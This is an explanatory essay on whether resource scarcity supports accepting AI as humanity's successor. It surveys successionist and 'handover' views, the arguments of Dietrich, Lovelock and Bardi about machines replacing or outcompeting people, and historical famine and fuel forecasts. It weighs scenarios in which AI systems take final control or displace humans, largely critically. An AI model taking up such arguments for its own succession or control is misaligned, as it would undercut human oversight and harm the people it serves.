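# Does resource scarcity give us reason to accept AI as humanity's successor?

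## What is AI succession, and how does scarcity enter the argument?

AI succession means that AI systems take humanity's place as the beings that shape the future, whether or not human beings die out. A successionist thinks that this would be good, or that people should accept it. The usual argument is that a machine mind far beyond any human one might matter more than people do, or might do more with the universe. A less common argument is based on scarcity. In one version, human civilisation will exhaust the resources it depends on, so something hardier should take over. In another, which doesn't assume a catastrophe, energy and matter are finite and would do more good in artificial minds than in human lives. Both versions combine a claim about resources with a claim about who should have the future, and either claim can be false even if the other is true.

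The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "successionism." Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. This description covers both futures where humans survive and futures where they go extinct, which would be very different for the people living through them.

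### Extinction, handover and transformation

Some people say openly that they could accept humans dying out while AI systems carry on. Over drinks after a symposium in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox reporter Sigal Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis has written of extinction almost as humanity's calling. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes her line that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

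Handover is the deliberate, irrevocable transfer of final control to AI systems while humans go on living, perhaps very comfortably. It counts as succession in the broad sense, since AI systems would be in control. But most of its defenders want it for the sake of the humans who would live under it. They see the AI as a trustee who manages an estate for its beneficiaries, while successionists see it as an heir who owns the estate.

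Humans might also turn into machines, through brain implants or uploading, which means copying the workings of a brain into software. Whether uploading counts as succession depends on whether the upload is still the same person, which philosophers dispute. Some guests at the New York gathering were transhumanists, who want technology to remake the human species but hope to keep some version of it going. A biologist there wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution and theirs. The biologist thought only a select group would make it through, so for everyone else the merger would look much like replacement.

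### Who holds such views

The most active organiser is Dan Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj and convened the New York symposium. Faggella's term is the "worthy successor". The journalist Shaun Sutner reports the definition in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*: a being that surpasses the whole human race in capability, intelligence, and "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". Much of the argument depends on the word "subsequently", which makes moral worth follow from ability. Most moral philosophers would want a separate argument for that step. Faggella expects humanity to "fade out" fairly soon after machines reach general intelligence. He doubts that people will have much control over the process, but hopes they can at least arrange a decent exit.

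At the symposium, Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether another carrier might take the flame further. His argument does not involve resources; the closest it comes is the phrase "ability to survive." Although Faggella does not make this case himself, someone who believed that humans were about to exhaust the planet could use the phrase to argue that a worthy successor is urgent as well as desirable.

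Faggella also interviews guests about what should follow humanity, and their answers differ. In an episode of The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that the successor should be a wiser civilisation powered by AI, not necessarily a machine that displaces people.

Elon Musk is the best-known person who seems to have moved toward accepting AI succession recently. In 2014, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* recounts, Musk posted that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but that this looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Musk repeated the idea in April 2025 without expressing that hope. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported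 on 5 October that he had recast his earlier warning as a possible form of success, while still voicing concern about AI safety. Teslo quotes him as saying that the spread of superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Teslo reads this as Musk making peace with human disappearance, but the remark itself leaves open what happens to people. In late November, the news site Axios reported Musk repeating an older view that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", which suggests that humans would survive and generally be looked after. Musk has also backed technology to join human brains to computers. The three positions touch on extinction, loss of control and merger, so it is hard to say which future Musk is endorsing.

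Nobody has a good count of successionists. Samuel, reporting for Vox from an invitation-only symposium on the subject, calls the view influential and not fringe, and says that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, thinks the view is neither popular nor common. Both judgements are therefore impressions from a small circle.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

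An essay by the blogger Scott Alexander helped provoke a louder argument that autumn over handover. Teslo takes Alexander to favour building a godlike AI, checking until humans are satisfied that it is fully aligned (that it has the aims people intended), and then asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a machine was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented. One builder of these systems told Teslo that handover was the best outcome available once superintelligence arrives, and much better than everyone dying, though not a preferred one.

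The dispute reached the AI companies on 25 November, when Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judges the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI whenever they use it to write code. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, counters that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz concludes that most companies know the public does not want handover, that none has a stable alternative,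 and that the only plan that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

This is a dispute about who should decide, and whether anyone can still stop the machines from deciding. A person can support handover and still think human extinction would be an unqualified disaster. Commentators do conflate the two, however. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) lists Musk's bootloader remark and Alexander's proposal among several things that produced the same feeling.

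A proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends handing control to AI systems that pursue the good. To address the fear of an alien future, it suggests a possible bargain in which current human values would govern the region of space around Earth, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. If such a bargain could hold, the scarcity of resources in a finite universe would not be a reason to displace the people already here.

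### Torres's objection to the word

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label leaves out too many people who deserve the same criticism. It covers only those who want newly built, autonomous machines to displace humanity, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Many influential technologists reject that but want a posthuman species made of transformed humans, uploaded or merged with machines, which Torres considers just as final. Readers who know only the word "successionism" may conclude that the people who object to it are on humanity's side.

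Torres separates two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, and then replacing humanity with it. Someone who accepts only the first step holds what Torres calls the coexistence view, while someone who accepts both holds the replacement view. This distinction justifies treating transformation separately from AI succession. Scarcity enters explicitly in Torres's argument that coexistence could not last. Ordinary humans would be obsolete but would continue to "suck up valuable finite resources" that posthumans could put to uses they thought better, so posthumans would have no clear reason to keep them.

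This is a critic's prediction, not a recommendation. It also depends on more than resources being finite. The sunlight falling on the Earth is finite, yet neighbours seldom fight over it. Torres's conclusion follows only if posthumans would want the small share that humans use, and no scruple or agreement would stop them from taking it. Torres also concedes that Amodei, one of the examples, would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out. The charge against people like Amodei concerns where their hopes would lead rather than what they advocate.

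### Three scarcity premises

A scarcity premise is any claim about limited resources used to argue for AI succession. The three main ones depend on very different assumptions.

| Premise | The claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Human civilisation will break down because resources run short. | Something essential gives out; no substitute arrives in time; recovery is impossible or nearly so; AI systems can do without whatever ran short. |
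| Allocation | Finite resources would do more good if spent on artificial minds, whether or not anything runs out. | Some AI systems have experiences that matter morally; they get more value than people do from the same energy and materials; the two compete for those inputs; a larger total of value justifies displacing people who already exist. |
| People | Humans will have too few children to keep civilisation going. | Birth rates stay low for generations; a smaller population cannot maintain its technology and institutions; AI can fill the gap, but only by taking humanity's place. |

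Almost no one has published the collapse version in full. Eric Dietrich, James Lovelock and Ugo Bardi each supply parts of it, and the complete argument is a reconstruction. The philosopher Derek Shiller defends the allocation premise, and the economist Robin Hanson has pressed the worry about a shrinking population. The collapse and people premises are in tension, since a shrinking population would, other things equal, use other resources more slowly.

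### What "running out" can mean

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is an amount that arrives or leaves over time. The balance of a savings account is a stock, and the interest is a flow. If the account holds £10,000 and earns 5 per cent a year, the owner can withdraw £500 every year for ever. Withdrawing £1,000 a year will empty it in the fifteenth year, though the balance will look healthy for much of that time. Fish and forests are roughly like the account because they regrow. Oil and copper ore are more like cash in a drawer, although copper, unlike burnt oil, can be reused.

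A sink is a part of nature that absorbs waste, as the atmosphere absorbs carbon dioxide. Producing waste faster than a sink can absorb it causes problems, however much of the original resource is left. A civilisation could therefore get into serious trouble from burning coal while it still had plenty of coal. Sink problems are easy to miss for anyone who thinks of scarcity only as running out of a resource.

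Much of the confusion about minerals comes from the words "reserves" and "resources". Reserves are the part of a mineral that companies have found and can extract profitably at today's prices and with today's methods. They are a small part of resources, which are all of the mineral that geologists think exists in usable form. Suppose a family eats four apples a day from a tree that holds 200, but can reach only 40 from the ground. It has ten days' supply. If apples in the shops become expensive enough to make fetching a ladder worthwhile, the supply rises to fifty days, minus the apples already eaten, though the tree has grown no new ones. The tree's supply is finite, but dividing 40 by four doesn't show when it will run out, because the reserve figure doesn't measure the total.

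Shortage, collapse and extinction differ in severity. In a shortage, people pay more, queue or go without, as when a bakery has no bread for a week or petrol is rationed. Collapse is a large and lasting fall in population, output and social organisation. A mining town goes through a small collapse when its pit closes, its young people leave, and its school and hospital shut for good. Extinction means that no humans are left anywhere, whereas the town's former residents are still alive elsewhere and some of their grandchildren may move back. A worldwide collapse that left only a few million survivors would be an unprecedented horror, but those survivors could still shape humanity's future.

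### The chain from scarcity to succession

Put together, the argument from collapse needs four claims:

1. The forecast is right: some resource or sink will fail badly enough to bring civilisation down.
2. The harm is permanent, so that survivors or their descendants could not rebuild.
3. AI would escape it, and could keep itself running through the same failure.
4. Succession beats the alternatives, including using less, finding substitutes, and building AI that helps people through the crisis.

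The argument needs all four claims to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, but the probabilities multiply whatever their real values are. An argument of this kind can therefore seem much stronger than it is when each claim sounds plausible separately.

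The claims are also in tension. A failure severe enough to end human civilisation permanently would probably shut down the mines, power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on. If AI could instead find a way round the shortage by itself, that would raise the question of why it could not find one for people too.

The people premise follows the same chain, with a falling population in place of a failing resource. The allocation premise requires no forecast, permanent harm or escape. Its defender can grant that humanity might flourish for a million years and still say that the energy would do more good elsewhere. Data on oil, copper or harvests could not refute that. The argument depends on whether artificial minds can have experiences that matter, and on whether producing more value could ever justify taking the future away from people who are already alive.

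## How do arguments from a human resource collapse to AI succession run?

Three writers come close to arguing that a failing planet gives people a reason to accept AI as their successor, but none argues that people should make way because they are running out of resources. The philosopher Eric Dietrich recommends that people build morally better beings and then die out. James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that the living Earth regulates itself, predicted that electronic life would take over from organic life. Ugo Bardi, a chemist in Florence and a member of the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, expects AI systems to compete with people for land and then mostly leave for space.

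### Dietrich's case for leaving

Dietrich made his recommendation to general readers in 2007, in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. The argument of Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* runs roughly like this:

1. Humans are "an extinction event" for other species, and their destructive behaviour is entrenched.
2. Humans also do terrible things to one another, because evolution gave them the tendencies. Teaching people to be better will fail, or will take draconian measures.
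3. Art, science and some other human things deserve to survive. Before AI became a real possibility, they justified humanity's continued existence.
4. People could build machines that have "the better angels of our nature" and lack the evolved urge to do harm.
5. So people should build those machines and then "exit, stage left".

For the first premise, Dietrich cites biologists who thought that up to 20 per cent of living species could disappear within 30 years, by 2037. He also cites E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species would be extinct in a century if people went on destroying nature at the same rate. Neither forecast involves a shortage of resources for humans. Abundance would make the premise stronger, because people with unlimited cheap fuel could clear land and empty the seas faster than they do now. Showing that humanity will never run out of oil or copper would therefore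 not answer Dietrich's argument.

The second premise relies on disputed evolutionary explanations of child abuse and rape. Dietrich reports, for example, that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse, and compares this with male langur monkeys, which kill a rival's infants when they take over a troop. But even if this is the best predictor, most children with stepfathers may never be abused. Suppose abuse occurred in 1 in 1,000 homes without a stepfather and 1 in 100 homes with one. The risk would be ten times higher in homes with a stepfather, but 99 in 100 of them would still be free of abuse. Humans could therefore have such an evolved tendency without it dooming the species.

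In the manuscript of *After the Humans are Gone*, Dietrich refers readers to a 2001 journal paper for a longer treatment that also covers sexism and racism. He reused that paper's main title for *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), a chapter in a book on machine ethics. The chapter reaches the same conclusion without mentioning mass extinction, which suggests that the ecological premise is not essential to his case. He argues that people have a duty to become more moral, that their evolved preferences for kin, group and mates stop them from getting far, and that machines could go further. He sees morality as centred on the "Copernican turn", the discovery that one is not the centre of the universe and that others matter too. Dietrich thinks that humans have failed to complete this turn in 200,000 years and that a moral machine would complete it at once.

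The chapter's own examples make its pessimism hard to accept. Dietrich notes that whole nations once practised slavery openly and came to see it as wrong. Their genes didn't change in the meantime. He replies, correctly, that moral growth is slow and that slavery persists illegally, but moral growth can be slow without having a fixed limit.

He comes nearer to a collapse argument in one passage. He warns that if people fail to build their replacements, they will eventually go extinct, as almost every other species has, and nature is unlikely to produce any replacements. This gives people a deadline, but the deadline follows from the ordinary extinction of species and doesn't require any resource to run out.

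Dietrich spends much of the 2007 essay on an objection to his fourth premise. Machines raised on a purely scientific view of the world might feel no wonder, and without wonder they might produce no art or deep science. In that case humanity would have died out without passing on what it wanted to save. He answers that the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why anything is conscious at all, would baffle the machines as much as they baffle people, and that bafflement can turn into awe.

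That answer helps only if the machines are conscious. In the 2011 chapter, Dietrich argues that consciousness comes "for free" because humans are machines with human-level intelligence and are conscious, so other machines that intelligent would almost certainly be conscious too. This inference is too quick, because two machines can share one ability without sharing other traits, as aeroplanes fly like birds but don't lay eggs.

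Even if all four premises were true, they would not establish Dietrich's conclusion that humans should go extinct. Machines so much wiser and kinder than people could protect the forests and help people treat each other better. Dietrich rejects this because he thinks that once such machines exist, human life would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". That treats people as mere carriers of art and science, who can be discarded once machines have both. Most people would say that a person's life also matters to the person living it. Dietrich himself says that the machines would be too moral to kill anyone, so people would have to bring about their own extinction, and he doesn't explain how.

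### Lovelock's forecast

Lovelock published *Novacene* in 2019, the year he turned 100. The title is his name for an age in which "cyborgs" replace humans as the beings who understand the cosmos. By cyborgs he means electronic beings that descend from today's AI and design themselves, not people with implants. The book's argument emerges from an extract, Lovelock's *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), and from the interview and quotations that Powell, in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, supplies:

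1. Gaia, the self-regulating system of life, air, land and oceans, has kept the Earth habitable while the sun has grown brighter.
2. AI will give rise to cyborgs that soon become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people.
3. Neither cyborgs nor people can tolerate temperatures beyond about 50°C, so at first the cyborgs will need "the whole organic world" to help keep the planet cool.
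4. Later they may remake the Earth's ecosystem to suit themselves, since they need neither oxygen nor water.
5. So electronic life will succeed organic life, and "organic Gaia will probably die".

Lovelock both predicts this change and welcomes it. He thinks people should feel proud as well as sad, and he describes them as passing on "the gift of knowing". He hopes they will enjoy "a peaceful retirement" while the change begins, and he doesn't tell them to hasten it or to die.

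Lovelock's physical premise is about heat and the services that living things provide, including how plants and oceans absorb carbon dioxide. It has little to do with stocks of fuel or metal. It also works in the opposite direction from a collapse argument, because the danger of overheating gives the cyborgs a reason to keep people around. If the premise were false, succession would come sooner. Lovelock writes that, without Gaia's overwhelming presence, cyborgs would "in no time be our masters".

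The protection looks weak in any case. Lovelock suggests that cyborgs might cool the planet by covering large parts of it with mirrors, and a being that can do that has less need of forests. Tom Chivers, reviewing Lovelock's *Novacene* for UnHerd, asks why machines that powerful would need to keep the Earth recognisable at all, when they could clear away the warm atmosphere or turn the whole planet into processors. The publisher describes the book as a vision in which humans and AI unite to save the Earth, which fits the first stage of Lovelock's story but leaves out the brown sky and missing oxygen of the later stage.

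Chivers mainly objects that Lovelock treats the whole sequence as inevitable and so gives up on steering it. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't follow that we should welcome the outcome or that we shouldn't try to protect ourselves from it. The consolation that machines would receive the gift of knowing is also open to doubt. As Chivers points out, they might colonise the galaxy and answer every scientific question without being conscious, in which case nobody would receive it.

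### Bardi's three versions

Of the three, only Bardi starts from a shortage that would hurt people directly. In *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015), he expects the burst of power from fossil fuels to last a few centuries at most, and perhaps less than one. Companies extract the best deposits first, so the energy return on investment (EROI) tends to fall. EROI is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. An oil field with an EROI of 20 yields twenty barrels for each barrel's worth of energy spent, while one with an EROI of 1 yields no net energy. Bardi cites research that puts the EROI of American oil at about 30 in the 1960s and below 20 half a century later.

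He doesn't conclude that industry must end. He considers an EROI of 5 to 10 reasonable for solar power, and about 89,000 terawatts (trillion watts) of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. Humanity used about 17 terawatts in 2013.

A year later, in the Resilience essay *Five Billion Years of Energy Supply* (2016), Bardi imagined a "self-reproducing solar plant factory" running on that energy. It would make solar power plants and more factories like itself, and would do all the mining, refining and transport this requires. A network of such factories, which he called the stereosphere, could spread over the planet as life once did. If it used sunlight more efficiently than living plants do, it could replace the living world. It might instead settle in deserts, on mountaintops and in space, where little or nothing lives.

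In the essay, Bardi compares solar factories to a herd. A herd that is too small can die out after a bad winter because the survivors can't find mates or defend themselves. Bardi thinks solar factories also have a minimum size for survival, which they would have to reach before fossil fuel depletion brings down the industrial system that builds them. In 2016 he couldn't say whether they had.

This is the closest any of the three comes to the collapse premise, but it lacks two parts of a successionist argument. First, the factory needn't involve what we would normally call AI, since Bardi says it could be no more intelligent than a bacterium. Second, he doesn't recommend it. In a note he declines to discuss whether the stereosphere would be good for humankind, saying it might bring "billions of years of prosperity" or rapid extinction.

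By June 2026 AI had moved to the centre of the story. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he credits to himself "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, starts from an experiment of 1934. The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled Paramecium into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi applies the lesson to people and machines:

1. Two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource; one must give way.
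2. AIs and humans compete for land, because AIs need sunlight for solar panels and humans need it for crops.
3. AIs are "more efficient and powerful", so humans would lose that contest.
4. Space has much better energy resources, and the Moon, Mars and the asteroids have minerals.
5. So AIs will mostly leave, and humans will keep the temperate and polar parts of the Earth.

Bardi compares the outcome to a treeline. Trees shade out grass wherever they can grow, but above a certain height they can't grow, so the grass survives there. A solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on Earth average about 200 after losses. Bardi estimates that space has an effective advantage of ten to fifteen times. He also estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the planet's ice-free land, such as wet forests, monsoon valleys and the far north, is bad for solar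 panels but decent for people.

This too is a prediction, and Bardi never says that people should hand anything over to machines. It is AI succession in the broad sense, since machines would command most of the solar system's energy. People would survive, but in smaller numbers and with simpler technology, and they would recycle metal from the ruins of the old cities. Bardi hopes the AIs will be merciful to them and thinks they will be.

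The essay's argument depends on the scarcity of sunlit land and minerals. The scarcity of minerals can't be a reason for succession, because people end up "mined out" partly as a result of succession, when AIs take whatever earlier humans had left in the ground. Bardi's own 2015 figures suggest that competition for farmland is a long way off, because AIs could use deserts first. He estimated that solar plants on part of the world's major deserts could produce 500 to 1,000 terawatts without much effect on farmland, which is 30 to 60 times what all of humanity was using in 2013.

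Without the competition for land, the essay gives no reason why people would be pushed aside, and AIs would still have reason to move to space for energy. People should worry about whether AIs would make that move, because if they stayed on Earth, Bardi's argument would point towards what he calls the extreme view, a planet plated with silicon on which nothing biological survives.

The comparison with Paramecium is also incomplete. Gause's cells multiplied without their rivals' help, but AI systems, as Bardi acknowledges, have so far spread because people chose to copy and deploy them. He thinks people are losing this control as AI systems increasingly train and evaluate one another. If he's right, that loss of control would explain succession better than any shortage of land.

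### The argument nobody quite makes

Bardi describes a deadline set by depletion but doesn't recommend AI succession, while Dietrich recommends it for reasons other than depletion. Someone could combine the two arguments, but no well-known writer seems to have defended the result outright. It appears more as a supporting thought than as a worked-out position. In a comment on Bardi's treeline essay on his blog, The Seneca Effect, one reader called AI doomed because it depends on a fragile industrial system, and thought that Elon Musk and others were trying to "race-that-clock". The reader was describing their motive, and didn't say that machines ought to win the race.

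People who write about collapse tend to see a role for AI other than as humanity's successor, or no role at all. Do the Math's *Dream Presentation* (2026) states the factual premise that growth must fail before long, because it has depended on ancient stores of energy that are closer to their end than their beginning. In *After the Alarm* (2025), Jem Bendell calls his view of societal collapse "non-luddite" and uses AI as a tool, including to plan his travels and his garden pond. CASSE, which campaigns for an economy that stops growing, presents AI as a danger to humanity in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*. In de Vinča and Bardi's *Civilization Collapse*, an interview for a conference in October 2025, Bardi himself predicts a human rebirth. He compares the society that may follow fossil fuels with the European Middle Ages and does not describe machines succeeding humans.

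What follows is therefore a reconstruction. It is the strongest version that the materials allow, and none of the people above has endorsed it.

1. Industrial civilisation depends on fuels, rich ores, fertile soil and a stable climate, and it is using them up or damaging them faster than nature restores them. (Factual)
2. Substitutes and restraint will come too late, so civilisation will collapse. (Causal)
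3. The survivors will never rebuild, because the fuels and ores that are easy to reach will be gone. (Causal)
4. AI systems can become self-sustaining before the collapse and carry on through it. (Causal)
5. Those systems will be conscious, or will at least preserve knowledge and art. (Factual)
6. A future with such systems in it is better than one with a few struggling survivors, or with nobody. (Moral)
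7. To secure that future, people should give AI systems resources and final control while there is still time, even at a cost to themselves and their descendants. (Moral)
8. So humanity should accept AI systems as its successor. (Conclusion)

Premise 2 has the most research behind it, notably World3, the computer model used for *The Limits to Growth*. Premise 3 has some support from Bardi's 2015 estimate that new deposits of coal, oil and gas would take at least hundreds of thousands of years to form, and that coal might never form again. But in the same paper, Bardi finds no fundamental barrier to running and recycling solar equipment for a very long time. If industry can run on sunlight, premise 2 is doubtful.

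A defender can avoid this by choosing the resource carefully. Fuel and copper won't work, since an AI needs resources "just as we do", as Bardi remarks in The Seneca Effect's *Artificial Intelligence*. The argument is stronger if the resource that fails is one people need and machines don't, such as food, fresh water or a bearable climate. Bardi's 2016 essay points out that solid-state systems need no oxygen or liquid water and could survive an abrupt change of climate. But even then, machines depend on workers who have to eat until they can do all their own mining, building and repairs, so premise 4 must come true before premise 2 does.

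Even if the first six premises all hold, they support something weaker than succession. They give people a reason to build AI that could carry on if humanity died out, but that AI would have no claim on humanity's resources while people were still alive. The argument needs premise 7 to turn this backup into a successor. A forecast of collapse can't establish premise 7 alone, because people could have used the resources given to machines to prevent the collapse or live through it. Someone who accepts premise 7 because machines would make better use of those resources is relying on the allocation premise rather than the collapse premise.

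## How did forecasts of famine and exhausted fuel turn out?

The collapse argument starts from a forecast that something essential will run short. People have made such forecasts for more than two centuries, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check what each author predicted, by what date, and what happened. The reason a forecast missed also matters, because a shortage that is only coming later than predicted would still support the argument, unlike one that was never coming.

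### Malthus and the arithmetic of population

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that a population with enough food doubles about every 25 years, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in the same time. Starting from a British population of 7 million, he calculated that after a century there would be 112 million people and enough food for only 35 million, leaving 77 million with nothing to eat.

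Malthus expected something to hold Britain's population down long before 77 million people could starve in 1898. Either people would marry late and have fewer children, or more would die from hunger, disease and war. He thought this pressure was always at work and kept the poor close to bare subsistence, so his claim has no deadline and can be wrong only about the mechanism.

Great Britain had about 36 million people in 1898, close to the number Malthus thought it could feed, although it imported much of its grain. The world's population grew from about 1 billion in 1800 to 8.3 billion in July 2026, according to UN figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). That is an eightfold increase, whereas nine unchecked doublings would have multiplied it by 512.

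The recent slowdown in population growth came from people having fewer children, not from hunger. According to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025), growth peaked at 2.28 per cent a year in 1963 and is now about 0.83 per cent. At the 1963 rate a population doubles in about 31 years, and at today's rate in about 84. Death rates fell over the same period, and birth rates are generally lowest where food is most plentiful.

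Malthus described the past more accurately than he predicted the future. Many economic historians think that before 1800, extra food mostly led to a larger population. Even then, famine was probably not the main limit on population. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) cites research suggesting that everyday malnutrition and disease limited it more, and that death rates in ordinary years were too high for populations to have survived frequent famines as well.

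In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a population forecast with an exact deadline, 13 November 2026. As DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recounts, von Foerster thought human ingenuity would keep most people fed, but that they would be "squeezed to death". He had fitted past population figures to a formula:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

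In this formula, the population roughly doubles each time the years left until late 2026 halve, so it reaches infinity at that date. The formula gives about 5.5 billion people for 1993, 33 years after publication, which was close to the true figure, but almost 11 billion for 2010, when there were 7 billion. A trend can therefore fit for decades after a forecast without being any guide to where it ends.

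### Jevons and British coal

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when Britain was the world's leading industrial power and ran on coal. Britain had mined about 84 million tons in 1861, and output was growing by 3.5 per cent a year. A century of such growth would raise yearly output to 2,607 million tons, about 31 times the 1861 level. Jevons calculated that at that rate Britain would have used 100 billion tons in total by about 1970, more than geologists thought it had within 4,000 feet of the surface.

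He concluded that the growth would have to stop. As miners dug deeper, coal would cost more, even though the mines would not run out, and British industry would lose ground to countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States. He expected this check on growth to become noticeable within a century.

Jevons also argued that more efficient engines would increase coal use. An engine that does a job with half the coal makes the job cheaper. If factories then do three times as much of it, they burn 50 per cent more coal than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, though greater efficiency doesn't always increase total use.

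British coal output peaked in 1913 at about 290 million tons. By 1961 it had fallen to about 190 million, less than a tenth of what the growth trend implied. Britain lost its coal-based lead much as Jevons feared, and the United States had overtaken it in coal by 1900. But he was wrong to dismiss petroleum and other substitutes as too scarce or too weak. Britain moved to oil, gas and nuclear power and became far richer. When it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, it still had unmined coal.

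### The famine forecasts of 1967 and 1968

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired American diplomat, argued in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that farm output in poor countries was almost static while the population soared, and that neither could change in time to prevent famine. The World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* (October 1968) reports that they conceded food production could rise greatly in principle. But they thought that from 1975 the United States would be unable to cover the shortfall, and they assumed that no other exporter would provide much.

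The Paddocks proposed sorting hungry countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and sending food only to those it could save. They listed India, Egypt and Haiti among those that could not be saved. Robert McNamara, then president of the World Bank, rejected such triage in a television interview. A March 1975 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes him as saying that nations "don't die. You can't bury them." He argued that the countries in need could still grow more food.

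*The Population Bomb* (1968), which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne, reached far more people. It opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Ehrlich couldn't see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980.

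World population grew roughly as Ehrlich expected, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion today, but the food supply grew faster. In the mid-1960s, the world's food supply provided 2,358 kilocalories per person per day, according to Wikiwand's *Dietary energy supply*. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* puts the figure at 2,825 in 2010 and 3,016 in 2023. The agency changed its methods between the two sets of figures, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the supply per person rose by over a quarter. Since the population more than doubled, total food energy roughly tripled.

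These figures measure the food available, which is always more than people eat because households waste some. They also don't show the large differences between regions. Africa's supply barely changed between 2010 and 2023, when it was 2,556 kilocalories, while Asia's rose from 2,694 to 2,991.

The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists great famines, meaning those that killed at least 100,000 people. The totals below come from spreading each famine's deaths evenly over the years it lasted.

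| Period | World population at the end | Deaths in great famines | Major famines and their causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1969 | 3.7 billion | 37 million | China, 1958–62 (36 million): forced collectivisation and grain seizures. Biafra in Nigeria, 1968–70 (1.3 million): war and blockade |
| 1970–1979 | 4.4 billion | 3.8 million | Bangladesh, 1974 (1.5 million): floods, the legacy of war and a cut in American food aid. Cambodia, 1975–79 (1.2 million): Khmer Rouge policies |
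| 1980–1989 | 5.3 billion | 1.6 million | Ethiopia, 1983–85 (800,000): drought, war, government policy and failed relief. Mozambique, 1981–85 (300,000): war and drought |
| 1990–1999 | 6.2 billion | 0.9 million | North Korea, 1995–97 (330,000): floods, drought and failed economic policy. Somalia, 1991–93 (240,000): war |
| 2000–2009 | 7.0 billion | 0.5 million | Eastern Congo, 1998–2007 (290,000): war and state collapse. Darfur in Sudan, 2003–05 (200,000): war and forced displacement |
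| 2010–2019 | 7.9 billion | 1.1 million | Nigeria, 2016–19 (340,000): war and siege. Somalia, 2011–12 (258,000): drought, war and failed relief |
| 2020–2024 | 8.2 billion | At least 1.2 million | Central African Republic, 2020–23 (553,000): war. Tigray in Ethiopia, 2021–23 (336,000): siege and forced starvation |

The death tolls are rough. *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025) describes its list as more a catalogue than a dataset, and notes that the worst emergencies tend to have the worst data. But no plausible error in the tolls would make Ehrlich's forecast right. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, his forecast of famine deaths in the 1970s was more than fifty times too high. India had about 700 million people by 1980, and the list includes no famine after the Paddocks' book came out in any of the three countries they would have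 abandoned.

The famines that did happen are also poor evidence for the mechanism. Bangladesh was very crowded and very poor when famine struck in 1974, as Ehrlich would have stressed, but food prices soared even though the amount of food per person hadn't fallen. Our World in Data cites research that attributes the rise to panic buying and speculation after floods made people expect a shortage. The poor then couldn't afford the food that was available.

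De Waal's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* reports that drought last triggered a famine in the 1980s, and that every famine triggered by a natural disaster struck a country with an income below $1,100 a person, in 2011 dollars. Almost every country has passed that income since the 1980s, though war can push a country back below it. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* links all recent famines to war or genocide, and identifies North Korea in the 1990s as the last country at peace to suffer one.

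De Waal and colleagues go further and conclude that population growth is not a factor in generating famine. A list of causes is weak support for that conclusion, because population growth could make a country poorer, and so more vulnerable to famine when war comes, without appearing on the list. The evidence does rule out the Paddocks' and Ehrlich's simpler account, in which too many people and too little food lead directly to mass death.

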